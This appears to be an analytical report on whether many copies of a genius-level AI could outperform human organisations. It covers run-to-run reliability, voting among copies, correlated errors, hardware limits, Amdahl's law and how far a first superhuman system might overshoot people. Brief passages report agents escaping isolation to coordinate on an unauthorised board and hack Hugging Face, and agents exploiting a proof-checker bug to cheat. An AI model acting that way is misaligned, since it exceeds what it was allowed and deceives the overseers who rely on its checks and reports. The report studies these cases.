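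Consistency was low for all 15 models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years in which ability improved rapidly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also affected how well many models performed, so copies could perform differently merely because their users phrase the same request differently.

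These findings may not apply to the newest models. The same formula gives Astra a consistency score of 0.97 on the computer-use tasks. But most of those tasks were easy for Astra, and a model that nearly always succeeds is bound to be consistent. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) is a harder test in which agents experiment with a chip's pins and try to rebuild its circuit. When the agents had no description of the chip's function, Astra's scores in two runs on the same task differed by 15.4 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 16.0.

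### When a check makes up for unreliable runs

If a flawless check can tell whether an answer is right, an operator can run the model until an answer passes. When each run has a probability p = 0.3 of success, this takes 3.3 runs on average, and 13 runs give a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. When p = 0.01, the same 99% chance requires 459 runs. Each copy is as unreliable as before, but a user who sees only the answers that pass gets reliable results, sometimes after a long wait. Formal mathematics comes closest to this situation, because Lean can check the proofs.

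Checks help even more on long tasks. Models' 80% time horizons, the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time, are much shorter than their 50% horizons. If a task has twenty steps and each succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole task succeeds only 12% of the time. With a flawless check after each step and one retry if it fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 82%. Allowing a second retry raises the success rate for the whole task to 98%.

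An imperfect check sets a limit that no number of copies can overcome. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The first answer to pass is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

and k doesn't appear in this formula. If f is 5%, a model with p = 0.3 ends up with a right answer 90% of the time, but one with p = 0.01 only 17% of the time. The check matters most where success is rare, which is where an operator would most want to use a thousand copies.

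In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that wrong programs could pass the tests in two collections of short programming tasks, because the tests covered only some cases. Weaker models produced such programs more often, so no number of attempts could raise their accuracy to that of a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. This makes sense because models solve easy problems early, and on the hard problems that remain after many attempts, a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

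Some work can't be repeated, even if a perfect check exists. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account can't undo the mistake by trying again. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish a coding assistant, whose user reviews each change, from a customer-service agent that acts on its own. A 90% success rate may be fine for the assistant but unacceptable for the agent.

A model that could detect its own failures would need less outside checking. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model how confident it was after every task. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on the general-assistant tasks they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An operator needs that distinction to decide which answers to discard.

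### Why copies can't simply vote

When there is no way to check answers, the obvious method is to take the most common one. Brown and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics with a small Llama model. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Some of these right answers were probably lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. Neither voting nor using a second model trained to score answers picked a right answer for most problems. With the extra attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

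Voting among copies works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost certainly be right. But if it is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong, and a large enough vote almost certainly will be.

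Using different models instead of copies of one would still leave many shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement is expected because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well. But agreement was higher between models from the same company and, more worryingly, between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

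*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on a vote. Fifteen models voting together got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, since the weaker models had as many votes as the best one. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, at least one of fifteen people guessing blindly would be right 98.7% of the time.

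Copies of one model have even more in common than models from one company do, so they are poor judges of one another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated better models because it couldn't recognise right answers it would have missed. The developer of the best model in a field has no better model to use as the judge.

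### What copies of a genius-level system would deliver

A copy has the same chance of success as the original, which may be much lower than the original's best result suggests. The successes that developers announce are partly luck, which copying doesn't reproduce. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in 80 artificial worlds, two models got two more attempts at each world. Further attempts succeeded in 49 of 70 cases (70%) where the first had succeeded, but in only 6% where it had failed. A single success is therefore strong evidence of ability but doesn't guarantee a repeat. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a larger drop when it ran a Claude Sonnet model five times on 87 tasks: the model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

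The evidence therefore supports "reliably copied" in the sense that whoever holds the weights can duplicate a system's abilities and weaknesses exactly, but not in the stronger sense that every copy does genius-level work whenever asked.

How much reliability matters depends on the field. A theorem needs only one valid proof, so a model that finds a proof in one run out of five hundred could still transform mathematics if a proof checker such as Lean verifies the results. A surgeon has to succeed with nearly every patient. Much scientific work is in between, because experiments can check hypotheses but take time and money. If a model produced one brilliant hypothesis among five hundred plausible ones, most of the work would still be testing them in the laboratory.

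Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of system produced the most impressive results so far. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from one successful group of agents, and a single success is compatible with almost any success rate. Failures are hardly more informative when success is rare, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of failing a thousand times in a row. OpenAI could start several hundred copies from the same saved state, keep them from exchanging ideas, and publish how many solve the same hard problem. That would measure how reliable one copy is without help from the others.

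## Many copies working together

Copies that work separately mostly repeat one another's successes and failures. If they cooperate, they can divide a large project among themselves, as a company's staff do. Some forecasters expect that enough cooperating copies of a genius-level system would outperform any human organisation. Many copies of a system slightly better than the best people might then matter much more than a single copy.

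### The "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave this idea its best-known form in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including directing experiments, and it can work alone on tasks that take weeks. The hardware that trained the model can run millions of copies, each reading and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps after extra training to make some of them especially good at particular jobs.

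In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turns the idea into a thought experiment about security. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. This country would take ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world takes. The figure of 50 million is illustrative, not an estimate of how many copies a data centre could run. Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives.

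No living person fits his description, since nobody is at Nobel level in most fields at once. Part of the country's strength would come from each member having far broader expertise than any human genius. His forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of what copies of a merely genius-level mathematician could do together.

Amodei doesn't expect such a country to transform the world within days, and he lists five things that would hold it back. Cells, animals and hardware work only so fast, and many experiments must be done in sequence. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power would let us predict only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments also slow change, and some things are physically impossible. Amodei expects the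 copies to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

He guesses that the country would make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast as people do now, so 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years.

### How many copies the hardware can run

The number of copies is the available computing power divided by the amount one copy uses. A rough calculation for the hardware that trained the model needs only two standard approximations. Training a model with P weights on D tokens takes about 6PD arithmetic operations, and generating one token takes about 2P. If the training took T seconds, the same hardware can generate

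(6PD/T) / 2P = 3D/T tokens per second

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs proportionately more hardware for both jobs. If each copy writes r tokens a second, the number of copies is

N = 3D / (T · r)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same hardware can then generate about 5.8 million tokens a second. Amodei says the models of 2024 wrote a page in about 20 seconds, which is roughly 33 tokens a second. At that speed, the developer could run about 175,000 copies. A million copies would need almost six times as much hardware.

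This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model, and the copies also have to read. On the other hand, the formula covers only the first stage of training. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages have begun to use as much computation as the first, or more, so developers now need more hardware for the same D. Amodei's figure of "millions" was based on the larger clusters he expected by about 2027, and it looks plausible to within a factor of ten.

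The speed of each copy matters as much as the number of copies. The online essay *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* argues that human-level AI could be extremely dangerous because it could run many fast copies of itself. A commenter objected that the copies might not be fast. In the commenter's view, somebody will probably spend an enormous amount to reach human level long before the system runs at a decent pace, and AI might think fifty times more slowly than people for decades. A million copies at that speed would do as much thinking per hour as 20,000 people.

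### How quickly copies could multiply

Suppose a developer can afford only ten copies of the first genius-level system. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, the same budget would pay for about 41,000 copies six years later. If companies also keep multiplying their hardware spending by 2.5 each year, the number of copies would grow about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues also cite a rough estimate by the researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year.

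| Assumption | Growth in copies per year | Time from 10 copies to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant spending, falling computing costs | 4 times | 10 years |
| Rising investment in hardware as well | 10 times | 6 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough estimate | 25 times | Just over 4 years |

Prices have recently fallen by even more than a factor of four a year. Genewein and colleagues cite two analyses of what customers pay for a fixed benchmark score. One found that the price has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, and the other found an average factor of 13. Part of the fall comes from companies accepting smaller profits to compete, which makes AI cheaper for customers but doesn't free any chips to run more copies.

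A low price for a fixed score also doesn't guarantee a low price for finished work, which costs

price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

If the price per token falls to a tenth but agents write ten times as much before they answer, each attempt costs the same. Failed attempts can also make a success cost much more than an attempt. In the July 2026 results of the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8% of them. If it used the whole budget each time, each acceptable project cost about $950, while the median human price was $200. The $950 excludes the cost of finding the acceptable projects, but it is too high if Fable 5 often stayed under its budget.

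The best models may not get cheaper to run, because developers can use every gain in efficiency to build bigger ones. Amodei notes that larger models tend to run more slowly, while more powerful chips speed them up, and that up to 2024 the two effects had roughly cancelled out. Genewein and colleagues also warn that much useful work may require the newest and most expensive models, particularly in contests such as cyber defence, where both sides use whatever they can afford. Developers may also prefer to use their chips for research and simulations. Copies of the first genius-level system could therefore be scarce for years, even while older models become almost free to run.

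### How much extra copies speed up one project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a calculation. It applies equally to extra workers. If a fraction f of the work can be split among N copies and the rest has to happen in sequence, the project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If a project would take one copy ten months and f = 0.9, ten thousand copies can finish the nine months of divisible work in about 40 minutes, but the other month of work still takes a month. The speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.00009), or just under ten.

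| Share of the work that can be split | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 909 times | 999 times |

Large human organisations already get most of the speed-up that comes from dividing work among many workers. If 90% of a project can be split, 10,000 people finish it 9.99 times as fast as one person, and a million copies with the same speed and skill finish it 10.00 times as fast. To do much better than the 10,000 people on that project, the copies have to be individually faster or more skilled, or lose less time to coordination. Adding more copies helps more when nearly all of the work can be split.

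Faster copies also shorten the steps that must happen in sequence, as long as those steps consist of thinking. In the ten-month example, copies that think ten times as fast as people would finish the remaining month of work in three days. If that month consists of waiting for cells to grow, it still takes a month. If the copies think at a fiftieth of human speed, the sequential month alone takes more than four years, so the 10,000 copies finish long after a single person would.

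Amodei's estimate for biology fits a case where about a tenth of the time can't be compressed. This is a guess, but he gives reasons to think that a shortage of talent holds biology back more than slow experiments do. A small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often more than one each. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. This evidence looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because it leaves out the equally promising ideas that led nowhere.

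Extra copies can also take on more projects instead of speeding up one. Amodei is open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one. Both mean going at least a hundred times as fast, but the two opinions are consistent if some delays are the same however much research is under way. If a project needs a chain of experiments that takes three years, nobody can finish it in one, but thousands of independent chains can run side by side in that time.

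It is uncertain how much more research would speed up if more researchers were added. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A developer whose effective computing power grows tenfold a year could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 in about fifteen months. But the same finding is a reason not to expect results to grow in proportion to the number of researchers. In the growth model for AI research described at the start of this report, λ expresses how much extra input helps. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as much research labour produces improvements only 100 times as fast.

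### DeepMind's route through groups

Genewein and colleagues treat cooperation among many agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. They argue that even if individual systems never became much more intelligent than people, millions of them could form organisations that were. A fully automated corporation might pursue goals and carry out plans that no single agent could. The agents could coordinate by bidding for tasks and resources in a market, or a central manager could direct them.

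The copies would supply enough labour. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at doing in about one year what tens of thousands of experts would do in ten. Thirty thousand experts provide 300,000 working years. If the 175,000 copies in the earlier example think ten times as fast as people and never stop, they do that much thinking in about two weeks. Meeting the deadline is harder, because the experts have already divided up whatever work can be done in parallel. The copies have to get through the remaining sequence of steps, including any experiments, ten times as fast.

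Central management might work better for copies than for people. A human executive can't talk to every employee, so large organisations need layers of managers, and information gets lost on the way. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI executive could talk to everyone. Amodei says a model needs about two seconds to read a page. At that speed, the executive could read a one-page report from each of 10,000 copies in five and a half hours, while a person who needs two minutes a page would take over eight working weeks. With a million copies, even the AI executive would need 23 days, and many reports would be out of date by then. The operator could copy the executive as well, but then the executives would have to keep one another informed.

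The copies might also have fewer conflicts of interest. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* argues that copies of one human mind would share identical values and so might be extraordinarily good at coordinating. It seems plausible that shared values would help them avoid disputes over status or pay. But copies that have seen different evidence can still disagree about the facts, and someone has to decide which is right.

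A group may also be unable to make up for an ability that all its members lack. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind authors, suspects that models trained mainly on human writing can't form fundamentally new concepts. By this argument, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Genewein and colleagues think that even if he is right, a collective could become superintelligent through scale, but they don't explain how the new concepts would arise. A fairer test than the Newton example would give a large group of copies instruments and time, since humanity needed centuries of observation and experiment to get from Newton to Einstein.

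### What groups of agents have achieved

The largest experiment on collective intelligence so far had very poor results. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with over two million members. They defined collective intelligence as a result better than the best member could achieve alone, which is a much lower bar than outperforming a human organisation.

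The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from an exam written to be too hard for the best models, and 98.4% of them received no comments. At least one comment gave the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for 0.14%. Working alone, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models the agents most often run on, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly.

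The main problem was a lack of discussion, but the discussions themselves were not much use either. On the 35 questions with comments, the discussion reached the right answer 8.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% and 20.0% for the two models alone. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. Li and colleagues then removed explicit answers from the discussions and showed the rest to nine models. Three models did better with the discussions and five did worse. Most of these changes could be due to chance, because one question changes a score by almost three percentage points. GPT-5.2 scored 5.7 points higher with the discussions, but its scores without them had differed by the same amount between two runs.

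Agents failed at much easier tasks for the same reason. Li and colleagues posted 103 school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments, and 93 got no reply. Of the 12 replies that attempted a solution, 11 were correct, so the agents could combine information from different sources when they tried. In another task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Agents ignored 35 of 50 such threads. The other 15 got 17 replies, only 6 of which continued the count correctly.

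The agents on MoltBook had no common task, and nobody required them to read or answer anything. The operator of a country of geniuses is unlikely to run it this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that large numbers don't produce collective intelligence by themselves, but weak evidence about organised teams. Li and colleagues cite research on people showing that a group's performance depends more on how its members interact than on their individual ability.

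OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project produced the most impressive result from an organised group of agents. If all of the roughly 10,000 agents in the successful group worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 human working years. OpenAI's staff and software also passed promising ideas between groups, whereas MoltBook's agents rarely passed such ideas to one another. But without a comparison with a smaller group, nobody can say how much the number of agents contributed. A month later, OpenAI said that single agents had written nearly all of its 722 mathematical manuscripts, so for many problems a better model may help more than a bigger group.

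Some software projects are easier to divide. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust, getting through 500,000 lines in under two weeks. Translation suits parallel work because the old program already specifies what each part of the new one has to do. Someone designing a program of that size from scratch first has to make decisions that all the later work depends on.

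Agents with a common goal can also start to cooperate without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The contrast with MoltBook suggests that a shared task encourages cooperation more than a large population does.

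Cooperation spreads bad methods as well as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. A group that relies on a flawed check can go wrong much faster than a single agent, because once one member finds the flaw, the others quickly learn of it.

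### Identical geniuses and the division of labour

Human organisations get much of their strength from members who know different things. A thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would all know the same mathematics, and none would know how to run a chemical plant. If this objection is right, the operator would have to retrain most of the copies before they were much more useful than a handful, so building a country of geniuses would take longer and cost more than just making the copies.

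But workers who start out alike can still divide their labour. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the differences between people in different occupations largely result from specialisation rather than cause it. Copies can specialise in the same way. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an operator could train one specialist on many simulated lifetimes of experience and then copy it. If the training costs $10 million and the operator runs 10,000 copies, the training cost is $1,000 per copy.

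There are easier ways to make copies differ. An operator can give them different instructions, so that one proposes a design and another looks for faults in it. Copies can also build up different memories, for example if one reads a company's accounts and another reads customer complaints. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation in today's AI groups often amounts to little more than different prompts for the same general model. These groups mostly save time by working in parallel.

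AI may be less handicapped than people by specialising only superficially. People specialise partly because they don't have time to learn both chemistry and law, whereas a single language model has been trained on text about both. But a model can process only a limited amount of material at once, so on a large project it helps if each copy concentrates on one part. It is unknown whether AI also gains much from deeper specialisation. In human history, the gains from specialisation built on one another. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. They think specialised AI groups might likewise free resources for further growth, but they see arguments both for and against this becoming important.

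The objection is stronger for judgement than for knowledge. Copies are poor judges of one another's work, and making one of them the critic doesn't change that. A different memory helps only if it happens to contain the missing fact. Extra training might remove some shared blind spots but could leave many others, because the specialists all start from the same model. Human science has some protection against this because rival researchers learned from different teachers and often want to prove one another wrong.

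Genewein and colleagues note that identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training would make to their weights. This presumably works less well the more the copies differ. An operator may therefore have to choose between a uniform population that learns quickly together and a varied one that catches more of its own errors.

A developer could test how much variety helps by giving the same hard projects and the same amount of computation to a single copy working for a long time, a team of identical copies, and a team of copies with different training. If the varied team did clearly best, even after counting the extra training, the objection that a developer needs more than copies of one genius would be right. If the single copy did as well as either team, the developer would have little reason to build a country of copies for projects of that kind.

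## How far the first system past the best humans would overshoot

The *overshoot* is the amount by which the first system to pass the best humans on a scale would exceed them. It determines whether a developer first gets a system slightly above the best humans or one far above them. Copies of the two would make very different workforces.

Developers improve AI in steps, so the overshoot can't be larger than the step from the last system below the best human to the first one above. Whether that step is small by human standards depends on how far apart the top humans are. If the best living chemist is only a little ahead of an ordinary professor, even a modest step could take AI from below the professor to well above the best chemist.

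### An estimate from the human-tier scale

On the scale that combines people and language models, the best models gain about 0.07 units a month. If g is this pace and Δt is the number of months between one system and the next, then

step = g · Δt

With six months between systems, each is one step, or 0.42 units, above the last. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab places the top performer 1.99 units above the domain expert, so one step covers about a fifth of that distance. The last system below the top performer might be just below or almost a full step below, so the next system could overshoot by anything from zero to 0.42 units. The average overshoot would be about 0.21 units, a tenth of the distance from expert to top performer.

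A lead of 0.42 units makes a small difference to scores on some tests and a large one on others. If a top performer gets half the questions right, a system 0.42 units above would get 60% on a test with a slope of 1 and 84% on a test with a slope of 4. The lab places a committee of experts 0.43 units above a single expert, which is about the size of a full step. On the curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons, 0.42 units corresponds to tasks nearly five times as long.

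The estimate is rough because the top tier is poorly defined. The lab's examples of top performers range from Fields Medal mathematicians to the top 5% of test takers, most of whom are far from genius level. If the best humans are higher on the scale than the lab thinks, AI will pass them later, and a step of 0.42 units will be a smaller share of the human range. A longer interval between systems would make each step larger. At one system a year, the step is 0.84 units, over two fifths of the distance from expert to top performer.

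### What would break the estimate

The estimate treats capability as one number, but a superintelligence must exceed human level in nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose AI passes the best humans in science in January 2026 and in managing long projects three years later, gaining 0.07 units a month in both. When it qualifies as a superintelligence, it will be only slightly above the best project managers but about 2.5 units above the best scientists, which is more than the distance from expert to top performer. If AI's abilities are uneven, the overshoot can be small only in those where AI passes people last.

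A new method could also produce a larger step. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a radically different training technique might improve with scale along its own curve, as transformers did compared with the older networks they replaced. They think a large jump from such a technique is unlikely but don't rule it out. They also worry about new ways of getting more out of existing models. If somebody outside the company finds a prompting method or software that greatly improves a released model, all its users gain the new abilities at once, without the safety tests that a new model would get. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, which shows how much such improvements can matter, although ARC Prize found this under test conditions.

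The third risk is an unusually large training run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. If that growth produces the 0.84 units a year, a developer that increased effective computing power a hundredfold in a single step would gain about 1.7 units. Its previous system could then be only slightly better than a domain expert, and its new one better than the top performer. According to Shah and colleagues, even a tenfold increase in training computation over existing models is rare.

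### Why DeepMind expects steps to stay small

Shah and colleagues base their continuity assumption partly on the history of technology. When thousands of people work on improving something, they split the work into many smaller problems. If the result needs all the parts, the other parts soon limit the gain from a breakthrough in one. If the parts can replace one another, progress is a sum of many contributions, and a jump in one has little effect on the total. Grace and others searched history for sudden jumps and found several in which some measure advanced by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. They had to search widely to find these cases, so Shah and colleagues conclude that such jumps are rare.

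The evidence from AI concerns broad measures of ability. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation needed to train it. Ruan and colleagues found that a single underlying factor in benchmark scores rose smoothly as training computation increased 100,000-fold.

Some apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score a test, because an all-or-nothing score can rise sharply while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 70% of the time produces a correct answer 3% of the time. At 90% per part the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%.

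This explanation is only partly reassuring, because users often need the whole answer to be right. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and add that researchers may identify the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump. A system could be slightly better than its predecessor at every step of a long proof and usually complete such proofs, even though its predecessor almost never did.

Their safety plan can handle some jumps in capability, provided that no model goes from incapable to reliable at a task in one step, jumps are rare enough to deal with individually, and each affects only a narrow ability. The third condition matters most for superintelligence, because a system that suddenly became the world's best chemist would still need other abilities to carry out a complicated plan.

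Gradual progress is no reason to expect AI to stop improving near human level. Shah and colleagues searched for principled arguments that AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable humans and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". They also point out that AI has surpassed people using methods quite unlike human ones, for example in predicting protein shapes. If they are right, AI would reach a level slightly above genius and keep improving, and the question is how quickly it would move past that level.

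### The case for a fast rise

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes, depending on how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. In the *fizzle*, each gain takes far more effort than the one before. Developers can build a copy of John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and a million von Neumanns achieve only slightly more than one. In the *combustion*, AI gradually takes over more of the world's research, and growth speeds up without any one system getting far ahead. In the *explosion*, the first system that gains enough from improving itself rewrites its own software or acquires much more hardware, and improves very quickly.

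Yudkowsky's case for the explosion rests partly on an AI's ability to improve the machinery it thinks with. Humans invented farming, science and computers, but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He therefore expects an AI's growth to be much faster than any in human history. The argument supports faster growth but doesn't establish how much faster, and he treats the size of the returns as an open problem.

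Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how much effort each improvement takes. If a company doubles its research effort while each improvement becomes twice as hard, the system improves at the same rate as before. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise sharply once the system does most of the work of improving itself. If its effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls instead, growth is faster than exponential.

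The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance gives how fast intelligence rises, so multiplying it by the time between two systems gives the step between them. But neither optimization power nor recalcitrance has an agreed unit, and the case for a very fast rise depends on Bostrom's reasons for thinking recalcitrance could be low near human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum essay, argues that most of these reasons assume the speed they are meant to prove.

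One reason Bostrom gives is that an AI might read at enormous speed and so quickly learn most of what people have written. According to the essay, however, what matters is how long researchers need to build the next, better version, which reading speed doesn't determine. Language models have since weakened Bostrom's argument further, because developers trained them on much of the internet while the models were still far below human level.

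Bostrom also suggests that developers could suddenly give a promising system much more hardware. According to the essay, they would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get. That is a good objection for training, but Bostrom's suggestion is still somewhat plausible for running a finished system, since the Go program KataGo goes from professional to far superhuman level just by searching more moves.

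A single missing insight might also be holding AI back, in which case finding it would take a system from below human level to far above. The essay calls this grossly implausible, given how complicated human intelligence is and how steadily AI research has advanced.

Progress might also be hidden inside a system. Suppose a system always uses the better of two components. One always scores 50, while the other's score doubles each year, from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and 160. The system scores 50 for three years, then 80, then 160. If the best human scores 100, the system overshoots by 60 points. The essay objects that Bostrom gives no reason to expect a component to improve within days, but the example works at any speed. Developers can guard against hidden progress by testing the components separately.

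The essay argues that science and engineering never move from clearly subhuman to clearly superhuman results in days or hours. Researchers have to get many components to work together, some calculations can't be split among more processors, and physical experiments take time. These are good reasons to doubt a rise within days, but the claim that the overshoot would be small could be wrong even if progress is much slower than that. If systems came six months apart and progress were 4.7 times as fast as today, one step would cover the whole distance from domain expert to top performer.

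Experts have long considered a very fast rise possible but unlikely. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 researchers in 2012 and 2013. They asked how long machines would take to go from matching a typical human in most professions to greatly surpassing every human in most professions. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within 30. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%. Only 31% of those invited replied, and some groups came from conferences on the subject, so the results don't represent the whole field.

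Later surveys, which Shah and colleagues summarise, asked instead about the pace of technological progress after machines outperform human workers at every task. Most respondents thought there was at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. That speedup would be more than enough to make the steps between AI systems large, if it applied to AI itself and developers didn't shorten the interval between systems.

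### How much AI speeds up AI research so far

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads, under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

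These two findings are consistent. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to do half the work instantly, and the 4.7-fold speed-up that would make the overshoot large would require 79%. The share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and at that rate it would pass 79% in late 2027. But the remaining tasks are probably harder to automate, and work that AI leads still takes time.

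The highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index shows no clear acceleration either. It rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or 15 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. By the threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, self-improvement would sustain itself only if half a year's gain of seven points multiplied research effort by about 2.7. The actual effect appears to be smaller, though it could grow as AI takes over more of the research.

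The quality of research done by AI agents also remains doubtful. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tackled two research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to give a failure rate, but the results suggest that agents are better at running experiments than at interpreting them, and an AI that designs its successor would need to do both.

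### Faster progress doesn't always mean bigger steps

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes two ways AI research could accelerate when each system helps to build the next. Each generation could gain more in capability, or the time it takes (the *generation time*) could become shorter. The first system to pass the best humans would overshoot them by at most one generation's gain, so only larger gains per generation would increase the overshoot.

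Ord discusses an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, the speed would in theory be infinite. But each generation is only twice as fast as the one before, so the first to pass any given level exceeds it by at most a factor of two.

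The opposite can happen when the generation time is fixed. Suppose capability A grows according to

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

Starting from 2, successive generations reach 6, 42 and 1,806. If the best human is at 50, the last system below that level scores 42 and the first one above it scores 1,806. This is an extreme example, but it shows that the overshoot can be enormous even if the research cycle doesn't get shorter.

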